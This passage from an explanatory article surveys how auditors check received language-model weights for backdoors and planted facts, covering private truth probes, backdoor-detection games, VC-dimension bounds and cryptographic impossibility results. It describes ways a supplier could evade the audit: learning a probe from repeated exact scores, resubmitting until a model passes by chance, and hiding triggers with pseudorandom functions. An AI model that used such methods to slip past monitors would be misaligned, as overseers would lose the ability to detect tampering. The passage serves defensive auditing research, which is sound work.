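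Liu compared public and secret tests more directly, but also used "probe" differently, to mean a reference prompt with a stored record of the features that the genuine model computes on it. The score measures deviation from that record, and the alarm thresholds were between about 1.1 and 1.5. For the substituted model, the score was 54.56 on 64 public prompts and 57.92 on 32 secret ones, so the test detected the substitution either way. If the substitute had been tailored successfully to the public prompts, the secret ones should have given a much higher score. The difference was only 6 per cent, so secrecy added little in a case where the public test was already sufficient.

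### Which copy should the auditor fit the probe on?

The auditor can fit the private probe on the trusted base model or on the received weights. Fitting on the base model prevents the supplier from influencing the probe's direction, provided that the base copy is unaltered, but the received model's activations may no longer correspond to that direction. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) showed that whoever controls the weights can defeat a detector calibrated on another copy, although the detector it tested was not a linear probe.

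An old threshold may also fail even if the direction still works. This happened when the role-play researchers moved a truth probe from plain text to a chat format. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied the same kind of shift in probes that stay fixed while the underlying model changes.

An auditor can look for such shifts by running examples with known labels through the received model and counting how many the old threshold still classifies correctly. *Operating-Point Failure* tried a check of this kind. The researchers chose it only after scoring one of their attacks and did not adapt any attack to it, so its performance against a supplier who has prepared for it is unknown.

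Honest training can also change how a model represents truth. In the base version of Llama 70B, Ying and colleagues found that probes fitted on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting answers changed to please the user. New probes fitted the same way on the chat version reached only 0.62. The auditor therefore needs benign fine-tunes for this comparison too.

Fitting the probe on the received weights removes the mismatch, since the direction and threshold then suit the model under test. Because the auditor has frozen the file, the supplier can't respond to the new probe. But the auditor computes the direction from activations that the supplier's weights produce, and the supplier could have fitted similar probes to those weights before sending them. Refitting can also hide a sign of tampering. If the supplier's changes lowered every score, the new threshold will be lower too, and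 the auditor will not notice the shift.

The supplier has the received weights and usually the base model too, so neither choice of copy keeps anything secret from the supplier. Using both copies is still worthwhile because they fail in different ways, although Dingeto's evasive model defeated both fixed and refitted probes. That failure might have been informative, because if a reading is well above the unknown-item baseline in the base model but falls to the baseline in the received one, something has changed. Dingeto considers such a collapse a plausible sign of tampering but has not built a detector for it. A detector would need the base model for comparison, tests against attackers who expect it, and a way to allow for honest unlearning, which can produce the same fall.

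### What repeated verdicts give away

An auditor who reuses a private probe gradually reveals it. Publishing only a pass or fail verdict limits this, because each verdict gives the supplier at most one bit of information. An exact average score gives much more, because it amounts to one equation in the probe's unknown coordinates. With exact scores, about 4,096 sufficiently different submissions could determine a direction with 4,096 coordinates, and about 100 might be enough if the activations vary in only 100 dimensions.

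An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts can still learn about it by collecting enough of them. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of data hidden in the numerical vectors that search systems store, points out that an outsider who can query a detector often enough can fit a substitute for it and prepare against that substitute. The study did not measure how many queries this would take, but it concludes that a lasting guarantee should not depend on attackers lacking access to the detector.

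In a weight audit, the auditor runs the received weights on a private machine, so the supplier never sees the questions. This is an advantage over an audit of a hosted model, where every question goes to the supplier's servers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore assume, as a worst case, that the company can recognise all the auditor's questions and receives them together before it answers any. They add that current practice requires auditors to notify companies before an audit.

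Drawing a new seed for every submission prevents the supplier from combining verdicts to learn one fixed probe, but the supplier can still resubmit until an altered model passes by luck. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of passing each audit, and the audits are independent, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With one fixed probe, a file that failed once would fail every time, but the supplier could learn about the probe by submitting slightly changed versions. An auditor can get some of both benefits by limiting the number of attempts and requiring each resubmitted model to pass the earlier probes as well as a new one.

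These rules disadvantage honest suppliers, who learn only that something is wrong when they fail. Once a probe is retired, the auditor could show them its facts and scores, but everyone should then treat the probe as published. Each replacement probe needs a new threshold, because benign fine-tunes may score differently on it. The auditor can set the threshold with the same clean models, but has to run the new facts through all of them.

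## Can any internal reading be guaranteed to find altered weights?

A guarantee would have to cover alterations that nobody has tried yet. It would specify a class of alterations, what the detector may inspect, how long it may compute, and a minimum probability of detection that holds for every alteration in the class. Experiments support weaker claims. For example, Khilar's search succeeded on all 14 backdoored models, but this is evidence only about backdoors made in the same way, and a supplier can choose another way.

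No guarantee can cover every neural network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can find certain planted behaviours, even with access to the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that detection is impossible in a restricted class of deep networks, however much computing time the detector has. Neither of these proofs, which assume access to the weights, covers a language model trained in the usual way.

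### A game with a random trigger

Partly because of the 2022 result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender judges whether a particular input triggers a backdoor, as a monitor would while the model is in use, rather than judging the model by itself. The models output only 0 or 1, and the game has four steps.

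1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original model f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can inspect the whole model and must decide which pair it is.

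The defender never receives f, because it could then find the answer by running both models on the input and comparing their outputs. In an audit, f corresponds to the honest customer-service model that the stranger could have delivered, not to the trusted base model. The auditor has never seen this honest model.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and every model in the class answers 1 to exactly one of them and 0 to the rest. If the attacker saw the trigger first, say input 417, they could choose an original model that answers 1 to 417 and an altered version that answers 1 to some other random input. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would almost always receive a model that answers 1 to a single input, together with an unrelated input to which it answers 0. No method could do better than guessing, because the alteration changes the model's answer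 on the trigger from 1 to the usual 0.

The defender can win if the attacker has to choose the original model before the trigger is drawn at random. The original almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so the altered model must output 1. An unaltered model outputs 1 on only one in 1,000 random inputs, so a defender who raises an alarm whenever the model outputs 1 is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

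Real suppliers choose their own triggers, but the paper assumes a random one. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an accompanying essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the random trigger as a simple stand-in for whatever actually distinguishes an altered model from an unaltered one. Without some such difference, the defender has nothing to detect.

### How much a class of models can vary

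With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. Linear classifiers in two dimensions therefore have a VC dimension of 3, and linear probes with 4,096 coordinates and a threshold have a VC dimension of 4,097. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the VC dimension is 1, because no model answers 1 to more than one input. For neural networks, ARC puts it at roughly the number of parameters.

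If d is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × d × ε

or one half, if that is higher. Defence therefore works only when ε is small compared with 1/d. In a class that can label d inputs in every possible way, the attacker can change the answer to one of them and leave the others alone, and those other answers give no clue to what the changed one used to be.

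When ε is small, the defender can win by using the received model's answers on a small random sample of inputs to predict the answer to the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the received model's answer. The samples have to be small so that few of them contain an input whose answer the attacker changed. The guarantee requires the defender to keep the random choice of samples secret, but it holds even if the attacker knows the method.

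The guarantee covers only very small changes. The proof limits the chance of failure to about 15dε, where d is the model's VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the alteration changes. If a model with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension of 7 billion, the proof guarantees the defender a 95 per cent chance of winning only if the alteration changes fewer than one answer in two trillion. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks and that learning often does better in practice, which would help this defence too. The method in the proof also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model.

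### Detectors with limited time

Theorists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions.

They also prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input so that an efficient defender, even when shown that input, can barely do better than chance at detecting the change. A truth probe is an efficient computation on a model and an input, so no probe could do better.

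The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs of equal size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe in both, but Bogdanov and colleagues say that earlier neural-network backdoors relying on such obfuscation are far from practical.

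Reading the internal computation does come with a guarantee for a simpler kind of model, the decision tree. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a share 1/2ᵏ of them reach any given leaf k checks deep. Christiano and colleagues' defence counts the checks the tree makes on a given input and raises an alarm if there are too many.

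Suppose that trees in the class have at most 1,000 leaves, and that an input raises an alarm if it passes through 20 or more questions. In an unaltered tree, a random input does so at most 1,000/2²⁰ of the time, or about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that the trigger passes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered tree. Every input with the same answers to all these questions also gets the changed output, so the alteration affects at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of inputs. If it affects no more than 1/2³⁹ of them, and *a* is at most 19, then *b* must be at least 20 and the defender catches the alteration.

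This defence needs no trusted copy and never runs the tree on another input. It works because isolating one input takes a long, visible chain of questions. Backdoors in other models may leave no such trace. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with finding a backdoored logical formula in which no single gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. An auditor who looked for rare activations one at a time could likewise miss a backdoor.

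### Triggers learned from poisoned data

The negative result for circuits applies to attackers who can write the altered function directly. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to a model's training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors installed this way have no cryptographic protection, because the model has to learn the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If the model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the poisoning fails.

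Hiding a secret key doesn't change this. Kaneko's key-localization proposition covers the two places the key to a self-contained backdoor could be. If the key is in the prompt or other input, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, poisoning could only have put it there through the training examples' labels, so the argument about learning still applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the products, divided the sum by 1,024 and compared the remainder with 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, models poisoned with the easy rule classified new sequences with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models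 reached 85 to 93 per cent. With the hard rule, both stayed within two points of 50 per cent. These poisoned models had fitted most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

The proposition doesn't cover a key that reaches the weights other than through labels, such as by direct editing. A stranger who supplies a finished file could have used any method, so the auditor can't assume the proposition applies. It also concerns reconstructing a rule from labelled examples, which an auditor usually doesn't have. It doesn't address detecting that a backdoor exists.

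Kaneko partly addressed the shortage of examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used an existing search method to generate likely triggers from the poisoned model and took the labels from the model's responses. For sets of up to eight strings, this defender needed at most moderately more examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy than one who had the true labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search used the exact response that the backdoor produced, which an auditor usually would not know.

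### A theorem about probes

Haralambiev, who ran the Liar and Fanatic experiment, also claims to prove that no polynomial-time probe can detect certain misaligned models. The proof concerns models with "PRF-like" triggers. A pseudorandom function, or PRF, has a secret key, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random bits. A model with the key can recognise a trigger, but an observer without it could study a million labelled inputs and still do no better than chance on the next one.

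The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, that a PRF determines the triggers, that about half of all inputs are triggers, and that the weights do not reveal the PRF's key. Under these assumptions, anyone who could predict triggers better than chance could also distinguish the PRF's outputs from coin tosses, which the definition of a PRF rules out.

This reasoning is sound for a predictor that classifies new inputs without running the model on them, but a probe does run the model. Haralambiev extends the theorem to linear probes, arguing that activations are easy to compute from the input. They are easy to compute only with the weights, which contain the key, so the extension doesn't follow. For example, suppose a model answers every trigger with an insult and everything else helpfully. Its final activations determine the first word of the answer, so a linear probe there could separate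 the two cases perfectly if insults and helpful answers never began with the same word. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the model as a black box, and only conjectures that the result extends to a detector with access to the weights.

The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes. It would apply equally to a Liar and a Fanatic with such a trigger, so it can't explain why the probes flagged one but not the other.

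Trained models probably don't meet the assumptions. If half of all inputs were triggers, an auditor who tried 20 random prompts would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing no bad behaviour. The Fanatic's actual trigger, a question about weight, was far simpler, and a person could guess it after reading a few transcripts.

Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour could make triggers more complex, because written reasoning allows longer computations, but he calls the complexity of real triggers an open question. Kaneko's experiment gives some reason to doubt that triggers would become more complex, since ordinary training failed to teach a model even a small version of a hard rule. The experiment is not conclusive, because the triggers Haralambiev has in mind would come from the model's own reasoning rather than from labels.

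### Ordinary fine-tuning and changed facts

A worst-case theorem proves that hard cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. The negative results therefore rule out a test guaranteed to work on every possible model. They don't show that a probe will fail on a model fine-tuned in the usual way, and they can't explain a particular probe's failure without evidence that the model contains something like the hard construction.

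ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction used in its proof. But researchers struggle to understand most trained networks, so a backdoor could be hard to find even if nobody used cryptography to hide it. ARC suggests that knowing how a model was trained might help. In its proof, a defender who had the attacker's key could easily recognise the trigger. Similarly, an auditor might learn more from the supplier's training data and code than from another probe, if the auditor can check that they are genuine.

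The results on triggers do not apply directly to changed facts. An auditor can't try every possible trigger, since there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters alone. But to mislead anyone, a planted fact usually has to appear when people ask about it in ordinary words. An auditor can check a pool of 10,000 facts one by one, although the planted fact may not be among them.

The positive result doesn't transfer either. A planted fact that changes the answer to one question in a million affects about two million times as many inputs as the guarantee worked out above allows. The supplier also chooses which fact to change, so the random trigger no longer distinguishes the original model from the altered one. Suppose two models differ only in whether they treat Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia. The definition of the game doesn't identify either as the original, so the auditor still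 needs the trusted base model or an independent list of facts.

A supplier could also combine the two kinds of alteration, so that the model states the falsehood only when a trigger is present. The hardness results are then relevant again, because the auditor could ask about the altered fact many times and get the correct answer every time.
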